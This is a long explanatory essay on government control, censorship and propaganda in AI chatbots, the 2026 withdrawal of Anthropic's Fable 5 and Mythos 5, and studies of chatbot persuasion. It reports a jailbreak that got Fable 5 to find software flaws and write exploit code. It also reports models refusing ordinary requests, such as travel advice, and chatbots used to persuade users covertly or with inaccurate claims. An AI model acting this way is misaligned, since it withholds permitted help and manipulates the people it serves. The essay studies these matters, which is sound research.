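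Developers evidently have a lot of control over the result, since Grok 4 Fast learned from much the same web as its competitors and refused no flyers or poems. For American models, cautious training and the content of the web together seem the most likely explanation. For Chinese models, the evidence points more towards government rules, because their refusals mainly concern subjects the state is known to censor, and companies must test for such answers before release. Records of government requests could help settle the question, but Asare-Kyei reported that none of the 16 agencies the Board asked supplied any.

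### How often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda

Audits of Russian propaganda disagree about how much of it reaches users. Much of the concern is about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that its content appears in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and concludes that the network almost certainly exists partly to influence language models. Chinese state media, by contrast, seem to have influenced them by accident.

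In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Later that year the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, found that nearly one in five answers about the war in Ukraine referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, reports that the major chatbots cited propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts.

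Other audits found much less. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 test in which researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site, usually with some warning about the claim.

The largest audit, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collect nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with the propaganda, even when the questions came from it. The share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

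| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated false claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| ISD | References to Russian state-controlled outlets | Nearly 20% |
| FDD | Citations of propaganda aligned with America's adversaries | Most answers |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Support for a false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Agreement with Kremlin narratives | Under 10% |

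Part of the disagreement is about what to count. An answer can cite a Russian outlet to contradict it, so citations will usually outnumber endorsements. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises NewsGuard for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Some of ISD's questions were deliberately biased or malicious, such as a request for sources on Ukrainian refugees "plotting terrorist attacks", and Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) notes that these drew more Russian sources. Suppose a chatbot repeats propaganda in 30 percent of answers to obscure questions built from it and in 2 percent of answers to ordinary ones. If one question in 20 is obscure, the overall rate is

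0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%.

An audit that asked only the obscure questions would report 30 percent, an accurate figure for those questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), the paper behind their article, Greene and Shapiro also fault earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them in unclear ways and ignoring chance variation in the answers.

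Obscure questions attract propaganda because few reliable sources cover them, a gap researchers call a data void. In the test of 416 answers, nearly all references to Pravda sites came from very specific questions that matched Pravda stories. This suggests a shortage of good reporting more than a successful attack on the models. But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has covered, so the two explanations overlap.

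Greene and Shapiro's result is good evidence that leading chatbots do not routinely repeat the Kremlin's main claims, but it doesn't show that the risk is gone. Models still sometimes cite Pravda sites, and Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, that researchers were still finding citations of outlets under European sanctions. The result also provides little evidence about China, whose state media had a long head start in supplying Chinese-language text.

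### What audits can and cannot detect

Audits are good at detecting unequal treatment. If a model helps with a petition in Canada but refuses to help with the same petition in China, the difference must come from the change of place, though the audit can't show who caused it or why.

A refusal rate alone is a much weaker measure because it does not show whether a model's answers favour one side. DeepSeek-V3 never refused to give an opinion on China, but all of its answers took the government's side. A model that declined to give any political opinion would look far worse by this measure, even though it favoured nobody. Many refusals can also be avoided by rewording the request, so the rate does not measure how hard it is to get help.

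Omissions are harder to count than refusals because researchers must first decide what a complete answer would contain. Pan and Xu used benchmark answers for this, and their scoring agreed with human judgements 83 percent of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a program that sorts Chinese text into sanitised and unsanitised writing with 91 percent accuracy, and reports evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. If sanitised answers are rare, though, many of the answers the program flags will be flagged wrongly. If 100 answers in 1,000 were sanitised and the program was right 91 percent of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 91 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. The program could still compare models fairly well, but a flag would be weak evidence that any single answer was sanitised.

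Framing can slant an answer even when every statement in it is true. A model might describe a war mainly through one side's grievances, or use one side's names for disputed towns. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined such features in answers about the war in Ukraine and found stable leanings in models that looked neutral on standard tests of factual accuracy. An audit like Greene and Shapiro's could miss some of this slant because it checks for known narratives, uncorrected Kremlin views and links to known sites.

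Audits that use a list of political questions also miss censorship on topics that auditors wouldn't think to include. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because an inscription on nearby rocks praises Mao Zedong.

Most of these audits also tested the models through a developer interface instead of the public app. Apps can add filters, like the ones Ablove and colleagues saw deleting answers from the screen. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes closed a whole conversation and erased it from the user's history. Their main count of refusals excludes these cases.

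Control tailored to individual users would be the hardest to find. Liu and colleagues sent each request in a new conversation, so the model had no information about the person asking. A company that steered its model's answers only for certain users, or only after weeks of conversation, could pass such a test. To detect this, researchers would need records of real conversations, which companies keep private and many users would not want to share.

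## Who can withhold AI, and the comparison with press licensing

Researchers can audit a model only if they can use it. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, and the public lost access to the better-known one for more than two weeks. Critics compared the order to old bans on printing. Such an order gives a ruler more power when more people use AI, fewer companies supply the best models, and competitors take longer to offer a substitute.

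### Users, suppliers and the cost of entry

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes one of the withdrawn models as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model was three days old, so this probably counts everyone who could have used it, including people who hadn't.

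Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in advanced models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In a 1 September 2026 index of model ability, the top four models were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights private, and the next four were open-weight (Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)).

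English law limited the number of master printers to 20, but in AI, cost alone keeps the number of leading suppliers below that. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at around $100 million. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. A new company can avoid most of this expense by starting from an open-weight model, but it will be some months behind.

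Estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones depend on what people measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity, including hacking.

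| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model on that date, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |

### What it costs to keep suppliers quiet

When there are few suppliers, a government has fewer companies to win over. Economists have studied this problem in the news business under the name media capture, in which a government gets independent outlets to suppress unfavourable news by paying or pressuring them. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) works out when a government can afford to do this.

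In their model, voters cannot tell whether their government is bad, but n news outlets may obtain proof that it is. If m outlets publish the proof, they split an audience worth a, and each earns a/m. The government can pay outlets to stay silent. Giving an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit costs the government τ dollars, and τ is high where bribery is risky or the law leaves few ways to favour owners. Staying in office is worth r to the government.

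It might seem enough to pay each outlet a/n, the amount it would earn if all of them published. But if every other outlet has agreed to keep quiet, the last one can publish alone and earn the whole of a. The government therefore has to pay each outlet as if it were the only one with the story. Silence costs nτa in total, and the government buys it if

nτa ≤ r.

Suppose that the story is worth $10 million to a sole publisher, τ is 2 and staying in office is worth $200 million.

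| | 3 suppliers | 30 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of silencing each one | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total cost | $60 million | $600 million |
| Value of staying in office | $200 million | $200 million |
| Outcome | All stay silent | All publish |

The government can afford to silence up to ten outlets. If each outlet had accepted a/n, an equal share of $20 million, silencing them all would have cost $20 million whether there were 3 or 30, so adding outlets would not have made the press harder to silence.

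High entry costs make capture easier because they reduce the number of outlets. Suppose outlets have a 50 percent chance of obtaining the proof when the government is bad. An entry cost of $250,000 would allow 20 outlets to survive on their audiences, too many for the government to buy, while a cost of $1 million would allow only five. More firms might then enter just to collect bribes, so a large number of outlets does not prove that they are independent.

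Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. National leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned at least 30 percent of the newspaper market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. This doesn't show that captured newspapers keep leaders in power, because a leader who stays in office longer also has more time to take over the newspapers.

AI companies fit the model badly. In the model, one outlet that publishes informs every voter. A chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked, so if only one of 30 companies answers honestly, the other 29 companies' customers are no better informed. Newspapers make money from scandals, whereas an AI company sells help with programming and paperwork, and few customers would leave because it refused a political question. In the model's terms, a is small, so silence costs the government little. Besley and Prat expect owners with other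 business interests to be easier to influence, and AI companies want government contracts.

The biggest difference is that a government can give an order. The model is about bargains, but ordering three domestic companies is little harder for a government than ordering one. Foreign companies may ignore the order, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

In an extension of the model that fits AI better, some outlets invest more in reporting than others, and the government pays off only the best ones because the rest rarely find the story. Similarly, a government that wants to withhold a rare and dangerous ability needs to deal only with the few companies whose AI systems have it.

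### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

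A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreign people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

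The government was worried about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

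On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 to only around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

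The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a week later that GPT-5.6 had permission for a broad launch on 9 July.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had called the system involuntary licensing and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

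### The case that this is press licensing again

Howard made the general argument three years earlier, in reply to a proposal to license the development of the most advanced models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore keep the full model away from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service. The people inside the company that developed the model still have the full version, which gives them a large advantage over everyone else. They can use it to build better models, and if most information passes through their service, they can also censor that information.

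Howard expected people denied access to try to steal the weights or train their own models. To stop them, the government would have to monitor computers everywhere, since even machines built for games can help train a model. He compared this with the time before the Enlightenment, when most societies kept education and power for a small elite. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and to make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Milton had likewise opposed licensing books before publication but accepted punishment for harmful ones afterwards.

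Howard thinks licensing would give a few companies enormous power, but he also thinks the controls would fail because weights are easy to copy. These claims are in some tension, though both could be true if licensing stopped law-abiding people while thieves and foreign governments got around it. That is a narrower claim than saying licensing would leave powerful AI with a handful of companies.

Within days of the June order, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, likened it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he recalls that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist printing, and he calls people who would block language models medieval obscurantists. He also argues that AI assistants will control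 most of what people read, so democracy needs many different assistants, just as it needs many newspapers. LeCun has a commercial interest in this argument because his new company, AMI Labs, is committed to open-source AI.

His history is partly wrong. The Church licensed printers and used them heavily, and historians doubt that the Ottoman sultans ever banned the press. But his argument doesn't require an example of a total ban, since English press licensing would also work. It depends more on his view that language models spread knowledge without creating it, which, if true, would make them much like printing presses.

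### The reply from danger

Mythos 5 can find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic says it does so better than all but the most skilled human experts. This ability is the strongest reason to treat such a model differently from a press. A seditious pamphlet has to persuade a reader to act, while a model can do much of an attacker's work for someone who could not have done it alone.

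The usual remedies for bad books don't work well here. Milton trusted truth to win an open argument, but argument can't restore a hospital's computers after an attack. To punish the attacker, the police must find someone who may be in another country, and by then the damage may already be severe.

The American limits targeted this ability. Officials did not publicly ask Anthropic to change Fable 5's output about politics, and the controls ended after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard against hacking. A temporary limit can be useful even if the ability is bound to spread. Barry's estimate suggests that defenders may have about half a year before an open-weight model can do what the best closed ones do now, and the June order provided for early access so that trusted partners could repair their systems in that time.

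A developer that openly releases a model loses the chance to correct a mistake. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within weeks because it controlled the servers the model ran on. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using the old version or removed the safeguards. A publisher who regrets a book faces the same problem, but a released model, unlike a book, can become better at harmful tasks such as breaking into banks when someone runs it on more computers.

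Anthropic accepts much of this reply. On the day of the order, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard.

The reply works better as a general argument than as a defence of what happened on 12 June. If weaker models could already find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from an attacker. The withdrawal also took away the model's other uses. The government's legal ground was the risk of misuse by foreign military intelligence, particularly in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied equally to Canadians. Mayer Brown calls this worldwide reach unprecedented.

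### What the history of licensing adds

England's government also defended licensing as a public safety measure, after a civil war that had killed well over 100,000 people. It had reason to exaggerate the danger of print, but the fear had some basis. Some speech can contribute to mass violence, as broadcasts did in Rwanda by helping to recruit killers. We therefore can't distinguish censorship from protection just by asking whether a government claims, or even believes, that it is preventing harm.

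The history also shows how easily rulers can turn such powers to new purposes. The Stationers' Company searched for Protestant books under Mary I and for Catholic ones under Elizabeth I. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could similarly demand, in secret, political changes to a model as a condition of release. It also imagines one party's national committee getting a new model before an election while the other party's committee has to wait. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but an unpublished framework would make both harder to detect.

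| | Licensing Act of 1662 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Pre-release framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Sedition, heresy and irregular printing | Misuse by foreign military intelligence | Advanced hacking ability |
| Duration | In force 1662–1679 and 1685–1695 | 18 days | Up to 30 days for each model |
| Publicity | Published law | Letter to one company | Unpublished when completed in August |
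| Appeal or review | Parliament could refuse to renew it | Lawsuit by a customer | No public procedure |

The American government's limits on AI compare favourably with England's press licensing in their stated reason and their duration. The American limits concerned what a model could do to computer systems, whereas England's licensers read books on law, history and heraldry. The companies that got GPT-5.6 first had a privilege a little like that of England's master printers, but theirs lasted 13 days, while a master printer could keep his for life.

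The American process looks less public and harder to appeal than the English one. Anyone could read the Act of 1662, learn who licensed which books and ask a member of parliament to vote against it, which is roughly how licensing ended. Anthropic's letter gave no details of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

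American courts offer a protection that Milton's printers lacked, and one customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers. It had a serious case, because the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. In June the law site Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a law authorizing it. But the Commerce Department relied on existing export law, and the restriction lasted only 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take. A company that expects to need approval for its next model also has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

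### Open weights as an escape route

Every copy of a model's weights is exact, unlike samizdat typed through carbon paper, and its owner can use it without permission. If downloadable models continue to lag by as much as they do now, people will be able to download much of what a government withholds today within three to seven months. But Raschka and the others measured the lag against models they could test, so it may be longer for stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

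The largest downloadable models need computers that cost far more than a household can afford, so many users pay a hosting company to run them. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) a day (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). A government can order a hosting company to drop a model, much as it can order an internet provider to block a website. Smaller models can run on a laptop without an internet connection, but they are less capable.

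The supply of open models also depends on companies that may stop publishing them. Meta's Llama 2 gave many start-ups their first usable model, but Meta has since become much less open. French Tech Journal reports that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not erase existing copies, but it could stop American companies from hosting them or publishing new models.

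Someone who turns to a Chinese model to avoid American limits also gets any political refusals that come with it. A skilled user can remove many of these refusals, but it is harder to find out what the developer left out of the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information required by the usual definition of open-source AI.

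Governments that already block foreign websites can make model weights much harder to download. China blocks ChatGPT, and since 2023 it has also blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for downloading weights. People there can use a VPN or a mirror site, but the files for a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes, which adds friction on a slow connection. Once one person has the files, others can copy them from a drive without crossing the firewall, though this would not work on North Korea's locked phones and tablets.

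Chinese companies offer excellent chatbots that are easy to use, which also gives China's government an advantage it lacked with foreign newspapers. Many of the Beijing students never activated their free VPN, and a student whose Chinese chatbot already writes good code and helps with homework has even less reason to seek out a foreign one.

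## Whether a biased model changes what its users think

A student who relies on one chatbot will often see its political slant but may not come to share it. Propaganda can even have the opposite of its intended effect, as Nazi broadcasts did in parts of Germany where antisemitism had been weak. Researchers have tested whether people change their minds when a model argues with them, when it suggests words or choices while they work, and when it gives them an answer they don't check.

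### Arguing with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. The discussions covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

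Averaged across versions of the test, the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side. A 200-word written argument from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

The team also measured what made a chatbot more persuasive. In one method, they trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

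| Change to the chatbot | Points added |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of several drafts, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the best of several drafts, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

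*From Hackenburg and colleagues.*

Choosing among drafts made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group that wants a persuasive chatbot doesn't need to own one of the largest models.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be the reason people were persuaded, though. When the team told one model to make up information, it made slightly more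 false claims but was no more persuasive.

### How much tailoring adds

Control of AI would give rulers the most personal influence over users if a model could fit its argument to each one. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue in *Slopaganda* that this ability sets AI propaganda apart from the press and radio, because a newspaper is the same for every reader. They report no experiment of their own, and the evidence so far only weakly supports their argument.

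Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring a model to each person. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with facts such as age and party, and used the same information to choose among drafts. These methods added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none added more than one point.

Even an untailored chatbot responds to what a person has just written, which may be partly why conversation was more persuasive than the written message. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more claims than a 200-word message, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The tailoring was also fairly shallow. A chatbot that had helped someone with work and family problems for a year would have much more information about that person than a survey provides.

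### Chatbots for candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested campaigning chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates, then measured the gap between the two groups' preferences on a scale from 0 (fully for one candidate) to 100 (fully for the other).

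| Election | Participants | Gap between the groups | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These figures compare people whose chatbots were biased in opposite directions, so one chatbot alone would have moved people roughly half as much. The effects are therefore smaller than those Hackenburg and colleagues found by comparing people who were exposed to persuasion with people who were not.

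Most of the shift in opinion in the United States came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump, while chatbots had little effect on people who already shared their views.

A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong opinion, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against. Most Americans had known about Trump for decades but had probably thought much less about psychedelic drugs. If that explains the difference between the experiments, a biased model should influence its users most on subjects they know little about.

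In Poland, some of the chatbots did not tailor their arguments. With those chatbots, the gap between the groups was 8.4 points instead of 9.9. This difference is well within the margin of error, but the margin is wide, so the experiment can't rule out a larger benefit from tailoring. Tailored chatbots, unlike untailored ones, made supporters of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski more likely to say they would vote. Supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, showed no similar pattern, so this may be chance.

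Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. About a third of each person's change in preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original opinion. A direct comparison of the two groups is less conclusive, because the gap in candidate preference had shrunk to about 26 percent of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who replied.

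### Would people listen outside an experiment?

The participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have put some of them on guard, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more persuasive. On the other hand, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI, which many people would never do.

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants earned a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. The researchers still think that the greatest limit on persuasion may be how rarely people choose to have long political discussions with AI. Rival sources also limit persuasion. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that people outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any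 of them. If two campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out, but it would not if every available chatbot leaned the same way.

Governments have had too few skilled people to argue with millions of citizens one at a time. The Chinese officials who fabricated social media posts in Zhanggong rarely argued with anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with randomly chosen online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. The result might not hold in person, because typed conversation suits AI, which can produce a paragraph of claims in seconds.

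### Suggestions while people write

People who would never discuss politics with a chatbot may still use one to help them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the rest.

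People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The effect size was about 0.2 in each direction, so the average answer moved by about a fifth of the typical spread between people's answers.

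Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since they were paid a flat $1.50. Those who wrote for less than 160 seconds showed a larger difference in their posts. But the difference was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes, and participants on average wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help. Only about 14 percent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, which means few of them could have changed their answers to please the researchers.

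The experiment did not measure people's opinions before the task. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others did so in a follow-up, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. They asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with a biased assistant shifted in the direction of its bias, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

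The same team had 1,485 other people write about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a biased assistant ended nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. About 30 percent of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information can't explain the whole effect.

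The researchers don't know what explains the shift in opinion. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The team measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift could disappear within days, or grow in someone who uses the same assistant every day.

### Advice on a budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied decisions as well as opinions. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and gave each a chatbot with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. The participants didn't know that the chatbot might be biased. In one task, they acted as a city mayor and divided money among four services. They showed the chatbot their budget, discussed its feedback with it and then made a final decision.

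| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

*Average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points. The last figure is within the margin of error.*

Participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when those politics conflicted with their party's. They weren't running a real city, which may have made them quicker to accept advice. But the task resembles the way people use a chatbot at work, and 48 percent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget.

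In the other task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Four out of five began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. A conservative chatbot made Democrats more favourable to causes conservatives usually support, and a liberal one made Republicans less favourable to them.

The effects were less symmetrical for causes that liberals usually support, like multifamily housing. The conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues found that the neutral chatbot also moved both parties in a liberal direction on these subjects, although it declined to take a side on most questions in a standard political test. Anyone who wants to require neutral models, as the American government does in its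 contracts, would have to decide what to do about this kind of influence.

AI advice can change how people judge something directly in front of them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

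### Do users notice, and do warnings help?

Most users of a slanted writing assistant don't notice the slant. In the social media experiment, 10 percent of people whose assistant agreed with them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those whose assistant contradicted them. In the later experiments, roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

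Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the writing assistants' bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Fisher and colleagues likewise found that people who recognised their chatbot's bias were influenced as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but they may have differed from the others in other ways.

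Warnings have worked better in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two of them, warned participants followed the mistakes less often. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following bad suggestions while they had the AI's help, but it made them less likely to repeat the mistakes on their own later. Unlike an essay on the death penalty, these tasks had right answers, so a person who became suspicious could look again and correct a mistake.

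A reputation for bias can also make a chatbot less convincing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists to correct popular misconceptions about economics. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. This gives a company or government a reason to hide any slant. But here the chatbot was arguing for the better-supported view, so distrust probably left some people with their misconceptions.

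These findings may differ because the people were doing different things. Someone arguing with a chatbot knows that it is meant to change their mind and can discount what it says, but a person writing an essay is trying to finish a sentence and may not treat a suggestion as an argument.

### Accepting an answer without checking

A user can also adopt a model's reasoning without anyone trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, defined as adopting AI outputs "with minimal scrutiny". Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, which can support or replace the other two.

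They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents. Checking an answer takes a few seconds, so the test shows fairly well whether someone bothered to do it.

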